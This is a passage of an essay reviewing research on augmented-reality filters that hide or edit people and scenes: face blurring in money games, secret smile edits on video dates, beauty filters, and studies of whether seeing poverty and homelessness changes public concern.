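Another argument for filters concerns people who stay out of public life because of how others treat them there. In 2024 Jacob Erickson proposed the *protective filter bubble*, a curated information system that "shields people from threats to psychological and physical safety" (quoted in Strecker and colleagues). The definition covers distressing media in general as well as threats aimed at particular people, such as hate speech and political persecution.

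Such threats are common online. PEN America's *Treating Online Abuse Like Spam* cites a 2021 Pew Research Center finding that 41% of regular users in the United States had experienced online harassment. Women and members of historically marginalized groups suffer disproportionately.

The case for protection depends on what people would do without the filter. A journalist who receives threats whenever she posts may feel that she must either filter the replies or stop posting. Critics of filter bubbles usually compare a filtered feed with an unfiltered one, which may not be a realistic option for her. If she stops posting, she loses contact with all her readers, including those who disagree with her politely. A filter that removed only the threats would let her and her readers keep hearing from each other. The same reasoning applies to an autistic man who can shop for himself only if a device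 dims his view of the supermarket.

Protection is harder to provide on the street. Suppose that strangers shout at a woman on her way to work, and she mutes them with selective headphones. She may then keep walking instead of paying for a taxi, but she also misses the warning that someone hostile is close by. An email service can move a suspicious message to a spam folder for the recipient to check later, but a woman on a dark street may need the warning immediately. Her headphones could instead replace the shout with a quiet tone from the same direction, which would warn her without repeating the insult, much like the outlines that Cheng and colleagues' participants liked.

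This argument does not cover the commuter. The people under the bridge do not threaten her, and she walked to work every day before she turned the setting on. Hiding them makes her walk more pleasant, but it does not let her go anywhere or talk to anyone she could not before.

### What the researchers did not measure

Cheng and colleagues' tasks lasted one minute each, in sessions of about an hour. FocusAdapt's participants came for two sessions at least an hour apart. Hong and colleagues say they did not set out to test their edits over an extended period. None of these studies followed wearers for weeks or tested what people failed to notice or remember because it was hidden. No one appears to have published such a test.

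In Cheng and colleagues' study, the controllers vibrated whenever a participant's hand hit a virtual object, visible or not, so the software detected the kind of accident that participants feared. But the researchers report no collision counts.

The closest evidence comes from AR that adds things to the view. In *On the Go with AR* (2025), people walked through a space and searched for physical or virtual objects. When there were more virtual objects, they were less aware of unusual things in their surroundings. Some later remembered physical objects as virtual ones. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) studied drivers who read AR text on real roads. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain sight, as when a driver looks straight at a lit brake light and does not register it.

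Unlike the distracted driver, who may still notice the brake light, the commuter cannot notice a tent that her glasses have replaced with a wall. Researchers could measure this effect with the method used in *Scene Awareness While Using Multiple Navigation Aids in AR Search* (2025). In that experiment, 24 people hunted for gems in a museum-like space using arrows or a radar display. After each round, they saw a list of four objects, two of which had been in the room, and said which ones had been there. They made more mistakes about the objects that had been there than about those that had not. If participants tend to say "not there" even about things they could have seen, a filter is likely to make them miss nearly everything it hides.

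Removing objects from view may also affect how well wearers remember things that stay visible. *Investigating the Effects of Physical Landmarks on Spatial Memory* found that AR users recalled the positions of virtual targets more accurately in a furnished room than in an empty one. The empty room had no furniture in it, so the result only hints at what happens when furniture is present but hidden. It is consistent with FocusAdapt, whose participants wanted to keep some irrelevant objects as landmarks.

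Longer studies would also need to check whether relief lasts. Doctors often advise light-sensitive people not to wear dark glasses indoors, because their eyes adapt to the dimness and ordinary light then hurts more. Filters that soften crowds, noise or clutter might have a similar effect. A wearer who felt better in the first minute could find the unfiltered street harder to bear after a month of use.

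## How people treat those whose faces have been altered

The studies of hiding clutter, glare and advertisements examined how wearers felt, while a smaller group of experiments examines how people treat someone whose appearance software has changed. Most of these experiments used photos or video calls, but they are still relevant to the people under the bridge, because an edit that makes the wearer's day more pleasant could leave the edited person worse off.

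### Dividing money with a blurred partner

Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test in *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions*, blurring people's faces and measuring how much money others gave them. In their two photo studies, participants recruited online each supplied their own picture. Software found the face, divided it into a 10 × 10 grid and filled each square with its average color.

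Participants then played two games for real money. In the *Dictator Game*, a participant divides $2 between herself and a partner, who has no say. Economists use the game to measure generosity, because she could keep everything. In the *Charity Game*, she keeps nothing and divides $2 between the partner and the World Food Programme. The researchers included this game because hiding a face can also make a decision fairer, as when orchestras audition musicians behind a screen. If the participant cannot see her partner's face, she might give more to hungry people, whom she cannot see either.

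Participants met a different partner in each round and could choose any split in steps of 10 cents. The researchers paid out one randomly chosen round of each game. They also ran a version with 30-second video calls, in which the blur followed the partner's face and left everything else sharp. In *New Technologies Have the Potential to Permanently Change the Fabric of Society*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with two of the researchers, Lorenz-Spreen says the calls had no sound.

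| Participants | What they saw | Change in a blurred partner's money, Dictator Game | Change in a blurred partner's money, Charity Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 | Photos, either all blurred or all clear | −$0.14 | No detectable change |
| 211 | Photos, some blurred and some clear | −$0.29 | −$0.20 |
| 200 | Silent video calls, some blurred and some clear | −$0.17 | +$0.23 |

In all three Dictator Game studies, participants gave less to partners whose faces were blurred. Pooling the studies, Köbis and colleagues put the increase in selfishness at about 15%. That figure fits the money participants kept, but the partners' proportional loss was larger. In the 211-person study, participants kept about $1.26 on average when their partner's face was clear and $1.53 when it was blurred, so the partner's share fell by more than a third, from 74 cents to 47.

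The 14-cent drop is the least precise of the three, with a margin of error of about 10 cents either way. It may still be the least distorted by the study's design, because those participants saw only one kind of face and had less chance to guess what the researchers were testing. People who saw both kinds could also have moved money from blurred partners to clear ones. But a wearer whose glasses edited only some passers-by would also see both, so the larger drops may be closer to everyday use. Lorenz-Spreen says in the interview that blurring had a stronger effect in video than in photos. That is true of the 208-person study but not of the 211-person one, which produced the largest drop.

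The Charity Game results conflict. In the 211-person photo study, the charity received 20 cents more when the partner's face was blurred, as the researchers had expected. In the video calls, it received 23 cents less. The 208-person study found no difference, but its margin of error was about 12 cents either way, so it could have missed a modest one.

Köbis and colleagues write that they have no convincing explanation, but they suggest a few possibilities. A live partner may matter more to people than one in a photo. Participants on a call also knew that their partner was deciding about them at the same moment, which may have made them more generous. Both suggestions could explain why partners did better in video than in photos. They do not explain why blurred partners did better than clear ones, since both appeared live and both were making decisions. The researchers also suggest that participants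 who saw photos already gave so much to the charity that blurring could hardly raise the amount. Yet in the 211-person study, blurring raised it from about $1.40 to $1.61.

The institute's *AI-Mediated Communication* summarizes the project by saying that people "reliably use de-personalization for selfish purposes" but unreliably for prosocial ones. The Dictator Game results are consistent, but the software decided whose face to hide, so participants did not use the blur for any purpose. The interview lists only the 2023 preprint as a publication, and no journal version or independent replication seems to have followed.

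### Moral disengagement and its rivals

*Moral disengagement* is the psychologist Albert Bandura's name for the ways people switch off the self-reproach that normally keeps them from harming others. They may tell themselves that someone else is responsible, or that the victim is less than fully human. Köbis and colleagues think a blur works through *depersonalization*. When the face is blurred, the partner no longer seems like a particular person, so keeping the money causes less guilt.

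The studies report no measure of guilt or of how human the partner seemed, so the case for this mechanism depends on how well it fits the payments. It fits those in the Dictator Game. In the Charity Game, participants who cared less about a blurred partner should have given that partner less, but on the video calls they gave more. If people disengage only when they have something selfish to excuse, the blur should have made no difference in the Charity Game, but only one of the three studies found no difference.

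A simpler explanation is that people are generous to those who might be generous in return. This does not fit the photo studies well, because the partner changed every round and could not repay a gift. It is more plausible for the video calls, where two people looked at each other and then each made a decision about the other. A participant may have expected less from a partner whose face she could not read, and so given less.

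A blur also removes the cues a face gives about someone's age, mood and character, and people may give less to a partner they know little about. Research on face coverings partly tests this, mostly using the *trust game*, in which one player hands money to another, the amount grows, and the second player decides how much to return. *How facemasks shape trust in social interactions* (Peng, Isoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in all three experiments judged masked faces more trustworthy than bare ones, so hiding half a face does not necessarily lower people's opinion of its owner.

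But people also judge others for wearing a mask, especially after a pandemic in which they associated masks with consideration for others. A digital cover carries less of that meaning. *Influence of protective clothing and masks on facial trustworthiness* describes an experiment in which Chinese participants invested about as much when software hid the lower half of a face as when they saw all of it. They invested less when it hid the upper half, including the eyes. The mosaic used by Köbis and colleagues also covered the eyes, so missing information remains a plausible alternative explanation to moral disengagement. The comparison is imperfect because the return on an investment in a trust game depends partly on the partner's honesty, whereas a dictator's payoff does not depend on the recipient.

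A more mundane explanation may be that some participants doubted that a blurred face belonged to a real person who would receive the money. Thirty seconds of live video should reduce that doubt, and the effect persisted in that setting, although a silent person with a pixelated face is still an unusual sight.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by showing a blurred partner together with a first name, an age and a sentence about that person's day. If missing information explains the drop in payments, these details should restore some of the lost money. Researchers could also check who loses most. Missing information should reduce payments to people whose faces usually attract generosity and increase payments to people whose faces don't, whereas depersonalization should reduce payments to nearly everyone. Köbis and colleagues have published their data, which record the recipient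 of each payment, so the second check may not need a new experiment.

### Smiles changed in secret

The edit in Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024), *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, was secret, unlike the blurring, which participants could see. The researchers recruited 31 single heterosexual people (15 men and 16 women, average age 22) for speed dates by video. Each person had up to four unscripted four-minute dates, and the study recorded 60 dates.

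During each date, software tracked both faces and slightly reshaped the mouth and the features around it, so that each person appeared to smile a little more or a little less. The shift was constant, so someone who laughed still visibly laughed, but with more or less of a smile than they really had. Participants saw their partner's edited face but not their own. On some dates the software shifted both smiles in the same direction, and on the others it shifted them in opposite directions. Participants answered the same questions about their partner on seven-point scales before each date, based on a photo, and again afterward.

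People were most attracted to each other when the software had raised both smiles. They rated conversations as better when it had changed both smiles in the same direction, even if it had lowered them. They also thought a partner with a raised smile liked them more, by about a third of a point, though they did not report that this partner had smiled significantly more.

The alteration to a participant's own face also had an effect, although she could not see it. Most likely, her partner responded to her altered expression, and she then saw that response. Men, for instance, spoke with slightly different vocal resonances to women whose smiles the software had increased. Simple imitation does not seem to explain the result, since the researchers found no evidence that people copied the artificial smiles.

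To test whether participants had noticed the manipulation, the researchers asked first about picture quality, then about whether the setup had let people form a fair impression. Finally, they told participants that software had altered the smiles in some conversations and asked whether theirs had been among them. Even then, participants' answers and comments gave no sign that they had consciously detected the edits. This result matters most for perception filters because the edit was small, ran live, and worked on people who were studying each other's faces with some care.

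The effect on attraction is less certain. The sixty dates were split among four combinations, with about 15 in each. Arias-Sarah and colleagues had calculated that they needed 33 people for a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. A study this small can easily miss a modest effect, and tends to overestimate the size of any it finds. The researchers also measured many things, and some results surprised them. For example, partners' expressions were most closely synchronized when the software had lowered both smiles. All the participants were in their twenties and had come hoping to like someone. The ratings measure their wish to meet again, and the researchers do not report who did.

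Participants in the study by Köbis and colleagues lost money because of an edit that others could see. The speed daters benefited, on average, when software increased their smiles in a way nobody could see. A filter can therefore change how people treat someone, even to that person's benefit, without making them look strange. But when the software reduced someone's smile, their partner was more likely to think they were uninterested, and they could not correct that impression because they did not know they were giving it.

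### Beauty filters

Most people have seen edited faces on social media, where the person pictured usually chooses the filter. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, used a beauty filter to study the *attractiveness halo effect*, the tendency to credit good-looking people with other good qualities. They took photos of 462 people of different ages and ethnicities and made a beautified copy of each. Then 2,748 participants each rated ten faces. No participant saw both versions of the same face or knew that half the pictures were beautified.

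The filter raised the typical attractiveness rating for 96% of the people and lowered it for none. The average rose from 3.57 to 5.01 on a seven-point scale. Raters also judged the same people to be more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy, although the filter added no evidence of these qualities. The lines Gulati and colleagues fitted to the ratings imply average gains of about half a point for intelligence and 0.3 for trustworthiness, with larger gains for sociability and happiness.

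The filter also weakened the connection between looks and some of the other judgments. One extra point of attractiveness went with 0.30 extra points of judged intelligence among the original photos, but only 0.12 among the beautified ones. Once most faces are attractive, looking better than others seems to bring little further advantage, and the filter helped the lowest-rated faces most. Gulati and colleagues suggest that such filters might therefore reduce the bias in favor of attractive people.

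Their own results on gender complicate that hope. Participants rated women as more attractive but less intelligent than men, and beautification widened both gaps. A wearer who beautified everyone at a meeting might judge her colleagues more kindly overall but judge the women less fairly relative to the men. The ratings also come from still photos of strangers, whereas colleagues who work together for months have better evidence of one another's intelligence.

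In *Swipe right?* (Appel, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023), 241 single women aged 20 to 28 each viewed profiles of four men on the dating app Tinder, two with original photos and two with photos edited in FaceApp, a popular editing program. Editing raised the men's attractiveness from 3.36 to 5.14 on a seven-point scale but lowered their trustworthiness from 4.58 to 4.34. Attractiveness mattered more to the women, whose interest in a date rose from 2.90 to 4.30.

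The results of the two studies probably differ because of suspicion. Appel and colleagues picked photos that women in a pilot study had recognized as moderately edited, and people on Tinder expect some embellishment. Their participants may have inferred that a man who smooths his skin is hiding something. Gulati and colleagues' raters had less reason to look for an edit. With only four men in the final Tinder experiment, some of the difference may also come from those particular faces.

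A perception filter would let the wearer alter another person's face without that person doing anything, so in theory the edited person should not lose any trust. But a wearer may forget which setting is on, or a viewer on a call may notice that a face looks too smooth without knowing whose software smoothed it. Either could then suspect the edited person of making the change.

### When only one person wears the glasses

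Chung, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Negotiating Dyadic Interactions through the Lens of Augmented Reality Glasses*, came closer to everyday encounters by putting two people in the same room. They recruited five pairs, four of them strangers to each other. One person in each pair put on Snap's AR glasses outside the room and chose a filter that would place a deer, cat, bear, clown or pig-bunny over the other's face. The partner did not know what the wearer would see. The two worked together for 15 minutes on a list of items for surviving in a desert, and the researchers then interviewed them separately.

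Four of the five wearers felt more relaxed because of the filter. One found her partner "more easy to talk with, more friendly". Four of the five partners felt slightly uneasy, and the fifth was indifferent. They did not know what the wearer was looking at, and the dark lenses hid the wearer's eyes. One said he felt inferior because the wearer could see something he couldn't.

The filters also changed behavior. One partner asked what the wearer saw and learned that the filter slipped off when someone turned their head. He then sat up straighter, leaned in and faced her more often, posing for an image he could not see. In another pair, the wearer walked around a whiteboard and leaned at odd angles to keep the filter on his partner's face. Both later said that nothing about the conversation had been unusual.

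With ten participants, the experiment shows that a wearer can feel comfortable while the person they are looking at feels uneasy, but not how common this is. It also had no pairs in which the wearer used the glasses without a filter, so the dark lenses or the mere presence of a strange device may have caused much of the unease. Chung and colleagues cite an earlier study by Miller and colleagues, in which logos covered people's faces in the wearer's view. Those wearers felt less connected to their partners than they did without AR. A friendly clown face and a logo may have opposite effects on warmth, in which case the choice of filter would matter more than whether one is used.

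Experiments on public speaking also find benefits for the person who sees the edit. *Picture the Audience* (Leong, Perteneder and colleagues, 2023) explored filters that nervous speakers privately apply to their listeners on a video call, a digital version of the advice to imagine the audience differently. *Effects of appearance modifications on oral presentation anxiety in video conferencing* (Gong and Kanai, 2025) tested the idea on 45 people, who each spent three minutes describing their strengths or weaknesses to an interviewer. Software replaced the interviewer's face with a stranger's for one group, a good friend's for another, and an attractive anime character's for the rest, and copied his real expressions onto each face.

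Speakers who saw a friend's face on the interviewer reported less anxiety and rated their own performance higher. The anime face mainly made speakers pay less attention to the interviewer's gaze. The interviewer kept a neutral to slightly negative expression throughout, so the friend's face comforted people even without a friendly look. Gong and Kanai did not measure how speakers treated the interviewer. A speaker who sees a friend's face might be warmer to him, but she might also tell him things she would normally keep from a stranger who is judging her.

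### Filters that people choose for others

In the games, the dates and the photo ratings, researchers decided which faces to alter. People who choose their own filters could behave differently. Those who already want to keep the money may be more likely to switch on the blur, in which case the blur would not be what makes them selfish. Or choosing the blur may remind people that they are avoiding someone's face, and make them feel more guilty instead of less.

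In *Filtering out Empathy* (2025), Schmidt, who works at the same institute as the blur project, let participants choose between an authentic video of a person and one in which AI had made the person's expression more neutral. Participants then decided how much to donate. The neutral faces had no significant effect on empathy or donations. This result fits the idea of depersonalization fairly well, because a calm face still belongs to a recognizable person. It would fit equally well if the filter was too weak to matter, and Schmidt planned to try stronger filters and more emotional videos.

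OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of Schmidt's 2026 follow-up, reports that neutralizing filters modestly increased empathy and donations, while filters that made people look sad or angry had negligible effects. It suggests that a calmer face may seem more credible or less demanding. The summary gives no effect sizes, so it is weak evidence for any conclusion except that filtering distress out of a face does not automatically remove sympathy.

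*ShadAR* (2026) describes a system that produces AR effects on request. In a workshop, 17 of the 63 requests concerned people, though the room was full of people, which may have inflated the number. One group asked the system to turn everyone around them "nude color", partly as a joke and partly to ease social anxiety. In Cheng and colleagues' virtual office, few participants made anyone disappear. People seem quite willing to change how others look and more reluctant to remove them from view, but these were small groups doing different tasks.

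No experiment has yet tested how wearers treat people whom a filter removes completely. Removal wouldn't necessarily make wearers more selfish than blurring does, because participants who saw a mosaic still knew that a partner was there and had to decide what that partner would get. Moral disengagement also requires some awareness of a person to whom one might owe something. If a man under the bridge asked the commuter for money and her glasses blurred his face, she might give him less. If her glasses erased him and her earphones muted his voice, she would keep her money without deciding to, and she would have no guilt to avoid.

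## What happens to public concern when a social problem is out of sight

If one commuter wears glasses that hide the homeless people under a bridge, it makes little difference to the city, but thousands of wearers on the same street could make more. Many of them vote, donate to shelters or write to the city council, and they might do less of this for people they never see.

AR researchers have raised this worry, but only as speculation. For *Co-Speculating on Dark Scenarios and Unintended Consequences of a Ubiquitous(Ly) Augmented Reality* (2023), Eghtebas, Klinker and colleagues asked 12 people in different parts of the world to imagine what could go wrong if AR were everywhere. Each participant brainstormed on the spot with a workbook containing pictures of their own surroundings. The researchers combined the ideas into seven "dark" scenarios. The project produced the idea of a beautifying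 filter that hides poverty, which O'Hagan and colleagues later discussed. *Do We Need Responsible XR?* (2025) repeats the concern and adds that the motive could be benign, such as putting more nature into a city walk to support the wearer's mental health.

The guesses of 12 people are only a reason to investigate. No one appears to have tested whether people stop wanting something done about a social problem when AR hides it from them. The available evidence comes from situations where something other than AR changed what people saw, such as an actor on a sidewalk, poorer neighbors or a busy week in the news.

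### Four steps between seeing and acting

A passer-by has to *notice* the tents before they can affect what she does. She then has to *interpret* them as a problem, seeing people without homes rather than litter or a protest camp. She will usually *attribute* the problem to a cause, such as high rents or the residents' own choices. Finally, she may *act* by giving money, signing a petition or voting.

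A filter that hides a tent encampment keeps passers-by from noticing it, but its effect on the residents depends on how those passers-by would have reacted. Someone who blames high rents may vote for cheaper housing, while someone who blames the residents may ask the police to clear them out. The worry about beautifying filters assumes that the first reaction is more common or more powerful. If the second is, hiding the tents could spare the residents some trouble.

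### Petitions beside poverty and wealth

Sands (2017), in *Exposure to inequality affects support for redistribution*, tested what people do just after they pass someone who looks poor. On 15 days in the autumn of 2015, actors stood on sidewalks in wealthy, mostly white parts of Boston. Each actor wore very shabby clothes in some half-hour sessions, and in others dressed well and behaved as if he were waiting to meet someone for a nice meal. A student with a clipboard stood within 20 feet of him and asked every third adult who passed to sign a petition.

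One petition called for a higher tax on incomes above $1 million, with the money to be redistributed. The other called for less use of plastic bags, and it served as a check. If people simply hurry past when a poor man is nearby, they should sign both petitions less often. The students made 2,591 requests in all. Sands's estimates imply the following average shares of people who signed:

| Actor | Tax on millionaires | Fewer plastic bags |
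|---|---|---|
| White, dressed as affluent | 14.2% | 20.5% |
| White, dressed as poor | 6.0% | 23.2% |
| Black, dressed as affluent | 9.1% | 16.5% |
| Black, dressed as poor | 7.9% | 20.5% |

Before the experiment, Sands registered a prediction that seeing poverty would raise support for the tax. Instead, support fell by more than half when the white actor looked poor and hardly changed when the black actor did. The small differences in the plastic-bag column could easily be due to chance, so people hurrying past the actor does not explain the drop.

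White men accounted for most of the drop, although Sands had not said in advance that she would analyze white men and women separately. It is also unclear whether the actor's race mattered. The drop was 7 points larger for the white actor than for the black one, but the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points either way.

This is the best field evidence against the simple view that seeing poverty makes people want to reduce it. But every session included an actor, so Sands compared a poor man with a rich one, not with an empty sidewalk. Support for the tax was highest beside the affluent white man. Perhaps seeing him made people more willing to tax the rich. If so, the poor man may have lowered support by less than it appears from the table. A filter would replace the poor man with a brick wall, and nobody knows how many people would have signed with only that in view.

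Sands offers several explanations. A poor man may remind passers-by how well off they are, and so they picture themselves paying the tax. Several people did refuse to sign, saying they were millionaires or expected to become millionaires. Alternatively, white passers-by may think they know what a white man can achieve if he tries, and so blame him for his poverty. Only the second explanation involves the attribution step, and the experiment cannot separate the two because it varied what people noticed but measured only whether they signed.

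The encounter was also brief. In a 2017 press release, *Exposure to inequality reduces support for 'millionaire's tax'*, Sands suggested that repeated exposure might reverse the effect. This is relevant to the commuter, who passes the tents most weekdays.

In *Unequal and Unsupportive*, Christensen, Dinesen and Sønderskov (2024) surveyed the same Danes up to three times between 2008 and 2017. They used official registers to calculate what share of the people living within 100 meters of each respondent had low incomes. Among the richest fifth, support for reducing income differences fell by 5.1 percentage points when the share of poor neighbors rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized difference. Among the poorest fifth, support rose as the share of poor neighbors did. The groups in between showed no clear change.

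When Christensen and colleagues compared different people at one point in time, as most earlier researchers had done, they found the opposite result for the rich. Rich people with more poor neighbors were more in favor of redistribution, probably because those who already favor it are more willing to live in mixed neighborhoods. Any survey that finds sympathy among people who live near poverty could be misleading in the same way.

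The Danish result makes it less likely that familiarity alone would have reversed what happened in Boston. It is weaker evidence about filters. A neighbor with a low income may not look poor, so the researchers measured how close poor people lived more than whether they were seen. The effect also came mainly from people whose share of poor neighbors rose. A filter hides poor people, which may not make rich people more generous even though the arrival of poor neighbors makes them less generous.

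People with little money react differently to the sight of wealth. Sands and Daniel de Kadt tested this in Soweto, a large and mostly poor area of Johannesburg, and published the results in Nature as *Local exposure to inequality raises support of people of low wealth* (2020). According to UC Merced's *Political Scientists Study Effects of Affluence in Newest Nature Publication* (2020), they parked a BMW 3 Series on the street in some sessions but not others. They asked pedestrians to sign either a petition to tax the wealthy or one about nuclear energy, which again served as the control.

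The British Psychological Society reports that people were 9% less likely to stop for either petition when the car was present. After allowing for this, the researchers found that the car raised the probability of signing the tax petition by 11 percentage points. The two effects nearly cancel, so the number of signatures for the tax probably changed little. The car seems to have made people more interested in taxing wealth but less willing to take part in politics. Sands and de Kadt note that this fits other evidence that comparing oneself with richer people makes political action feel less worthwhile.

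A 2025 online experiment in PNAS Nexus produced a similar split between rich and poor. Computational social scientist Milena Tsvetkova and her colleagues varied whose wealth each participant could observe before voting on redistribution. Poor participants who saw the rich demanded much higher taxes, while rich participants did not raise their support in any setup, according to Nautilus' *How to Actually Combat Economic Inequality*. *Whom you observe in your daily life alters your willingness to tax* (Petrova, 2025) reports that seeing more wealth also left people more polarized and more dissatisfied.

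A filter could hide wealth as easily as poverty. If a wearer in Soweto grew tense at the sight of expensive cars, software designed to keep her calm might make them look ordinary. She would feel better, but on this evidence she would also be less inclined to support taxing their owners. The argument that hiding inequality protects it is stronger in her case than in the commuter's.

### The same neighborhoods, together or apart

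The experiment closest to a perception filter used edited photographs. Davidai, Goya-Tocchetto and Lawson (2024), in *Economic segregation is associated with reduced concerns about economic inequality*, showed 503 people aerial pictures of rich and poor neighborhoods in four South African cities. Some saw rich and poor neighborhoods side by side, while others saw the same neighborhoods edited to appear on separate screens. Everyone then gave their views on inequality in South Africa as a whole.

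People who saw the neighborhoods apart were less concerned about inequality than the other group, by more than half a standard deviation, even though both groups had seen the same amount of poverty. They also thought the distribution of resources was fairer and were more willing to tolerate it.

In two smaller experiments, Davidai and colleagues showed each participant the same 20 employees of a company, grouped into offices in two ways. Participants recognized that pay was equally unequal in both versions, but they were less troubled when high and low earners worked in separate offices. Separating them made the gap less striking without hiding any facts, so the effect occurs at the interpretation step.

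This counts against the idea that the commuter's filter is harmless as long as she reads the news. She may know how many people sleep outside in her city and still feel less troubled by the number if she never sees a tent on the way to a well-paid job. The comparison is limited, though, because Davidai and colleagues did not remove the poor from anyone's view, their participants answered within minutes, and nobody had to give up anything for their opinion.

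The researchers also analyzed 8,764 survey responses from across the United States. People in areas where rich and poor live further apart were less concerned about inequality, and the association had the same direction in all 918 versions of the analysis. But people who don't mind inequality may choose to live in such areas, and repeating the analysis in different ways does not rule that out.

Seeing rich and poor together raised concern in these experiments but lowered support for a tax in Boston. This may be partly because the participants had nothing at stake in South Africa, whereas some of the people on Boston's sidewalks could imagine paying the tax. How people explain differences in income may also matter. In one of the later experiments, participants were less inclined to explain people's incomes by their personal qualities when rich and poor lived in different cities, so separation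 reduced blame as well as concern. A person who sees a beggar outside an expensive restaurant may be more disturbed by the contrast and also more ready to decide that he caused his own poverty. Which reaction is stronger could depend on whether someone then asks for her opinion or for money.

### Seeing homeless people

Support for a tax is a rather indirect measure of how people feel about an encampment. In *Revisiting the contact hypothesis*, Lee, Farrell and Link (2004) used a 1990 telephone survey to study attitudes to homeless people themselves. They wanted to know whether even fleeting, unequal contact with a stigmatized group improves attitudes toward it. Penn State's *Exposure to homeless people increases sympathetic public attitudes* gives the sample as 1,388 adults and lists four kinds of exposure: information from others, seeing homeless people in public, talking with them, and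 having been homeless or knowing someone who was.

All four kinds of exposure to homelessness were associated with more sympathy for homeless people. People with more exposure were also more likely to blame homelessness on social conditions than on individuals. Those who knew about homelessness only from the media were less sympathetic, more likely to think homeless people dangerous, and less likely to support their right to be in public places.

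If exposure causes these differences, the commuter's filter would make her more like the media-only group. Lee and colleagues tried to account for people choosing their exposure and giving answers that sound kind. But they had only one survey from one year, and that sort of data suggested an effect in the wrong direction in Denmark. The media-only group was also older, more rural and more female than the rest, and may have differed for reasons unrelated to what they saw.

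Closer contact seems to have the clearest effect on what people think causes homelessness. Knecht and Martinez (2009), in *Humanizing the homeless*, surveyed volunteers before and after a one-day event that offered services to homeless people. Afterward the volunteers were far less likely to attribute homelessness to individual characteristics. But they had chosen to help, and they talked with the people they met. Someone who walks past a tent has much less contact, and may keep whatever explanation they already had.

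Sympathy also does not determine which policies people support. The political scientists Scott Clifford and Spencer Piston surveyed 861 American adults in late 2014 and describe the results in The Monkey Cage's *Americans want to help the homeless* (2017). Sixty percent supported government aid to homeless people and 65% supported subsidized housing. Yet 52% wanted to ban begging, and 46% wanted to ban sleeping in public, while 30% opposed that ban. Among those who favored aid, 47% also favored banning begging.

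Clifford and Piston attribute this to disgust, which makes people want distance from something without necessarily making them hate it. They measured how easily each person felt disgusted by things like moldy food. Easily disgusted people supported the bans more than others did, but they supported aid just as much and showed no greater dislike of homeless people.

The researchers then gave participants one of two short texts. After a neutral paragraph about homelessness, easily disgusted readers were about 11 points more likely than others to support a ban on begging. After a paragraph that mentioned public urination, litter and sanitation, the gap was 24 points. The gap in support for a ban on sleeping in public was 17 points after the neutral text and 23 after the other. A few sentences were enough to bring out the wish for distance, even though participants saw no homeless people.

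If the wish for distance drives support for bans, a filter could satisfy it privately. A wearer who no longer sees the camp, and no longer smells it thanks to another device, has less reason to ask the city to remove it. She might still vote for housing, since disgust had no measurable effect on that. She might even take in more information, since Clifford and Jerit (2018) found that disgust leads people to avoid a subject and respond less to new facts, whereas anxiety leads them to look for information about a threat.

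This is the best argument that hiding the tents could help the people who live in them, but it rests on a guess about what wearers would do. Clifford and Piston varied what people read, not what they saw on the street. In the 1990 survey, the media-only respondents, who rarely saw homeless people in person, were less willing than others to let them use public space.

Clearing homeless encampments remains politically contested. *Many believe poverty and homelessness are increasing* (AP-NORC, 2025), which reports an August 2025 poll of 1,121 adults, found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support it. A filter that hid encampments could quiet both the wearers who want the tents removed and those who would object if the police came to remove them.

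### Learning about a problem from reports

People care about many things they have never seen, so news and statistics might sustain concern even when the tents are out of sight. In one well-studied case, air pollution in China, they worked better than eyesight. For years, people in Chinese cities could see the haze, but many misinterpreted it. Officials and journalists often called it fog, and the researchers explain on VoxChina that few people knew about PM2.5, the fine airborne particles that cause much of the harm.

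In 2013 China's government began monitoring fine-particle pollution and publishing the readings in real time. *From Fog to Smog* (Barwick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that people then did more to avoid polluted outdoor air and spent more on protective products, which reduced deaths from pollution. By conservative estimates, the health benefits were worth about ten times the program's cost.

A person whose glasses turn a gray sky blue can still protect herself by checking an air-quality reading. Pollution is unusually easy to handle this way because the danger is her own, a number measures it well, and she can respond by staying indoors or buying a mask. But a commuter whose glasses hide the people living under a bridge gains nothing for herself by learning how many there are, and those people depend on others for most of what they need.

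Whether people receive help can depend on what else is in the news. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examines about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002, comparing those that happened when American news was full of other events, such as the Olympic Games, with those that happened in quiet weeks. Because the Olympics do not affect how much help an earthquake victim needs, Eisensee and Strömberg argue that any difference in relief comes from lost coverage.

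They measured how crowded the news was by the time given to the top three stories. *Natural disasters and news media bias* (2017) quotes the main estimates. An extra 2.4 minutes on those stories lowered a disaster's chance of being in the news by 4 percentage points and its chance of receiving American relief by 3. About 10% of disasters made the news and 20% received relief, so these are large changes. Dividing one by the other gives a sense of how much coverage matters:

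3 points less relief ÷ 4 points less coverage = 0.75

If lost coverage was the only cause, roughly three of every four disasters that dropped out of the news also lost their relief. That ratio applies only to disasters on the edge of being newsworthy, because a catastrophe that kills tens of thousands gets covered in any week. For less deadly disasters, Duck of Minerva's *The Olympics Make You Care Less About Milwaukee* cites another of the paper's findings, that a disaster at the busiest time for news needed six times as many casualties as one at the quietest time to have the same chance of relief.

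The economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess had found a related pattern within India in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002). When harvests failed or floods destroyed crops, state governments gave out more food and relief where newspaper circulation was higher. States with many newspaper readers also differ in other ways, so the Olympics are a cleaner test. But the Indian study is closer to the commuter's situation, because the officials answered to the voters who read the papers.

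Both studies link noticing a problem directly to government action, without measuring what the public thought in between. They show that reports can bring help to people whom most voters and officials will never see, but also how arbitrary that help can be.

Some problems consistently get less news coverage than others. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that coverage of disasters abroad was heavily skewed toward earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, and away from floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. An encampment that grows by a tent or two each month is more like a drought than an earthquake, in that journalists have no particular day on which to report it. Someone who walks past every morning can still see it grow.

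The content of the reports also matters, though perhaps not much. *Shifting Narratives* (2025) compared the themes of American news about homelessness with the tone of posts about it on X. Posts tended to be more positive when there was more coverage of economic and health topics, and more negative when there was more coverage of education. These correlations were weak, and public mood may have shaped the news as much as the reverse.

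### When hiding the tents would matter most

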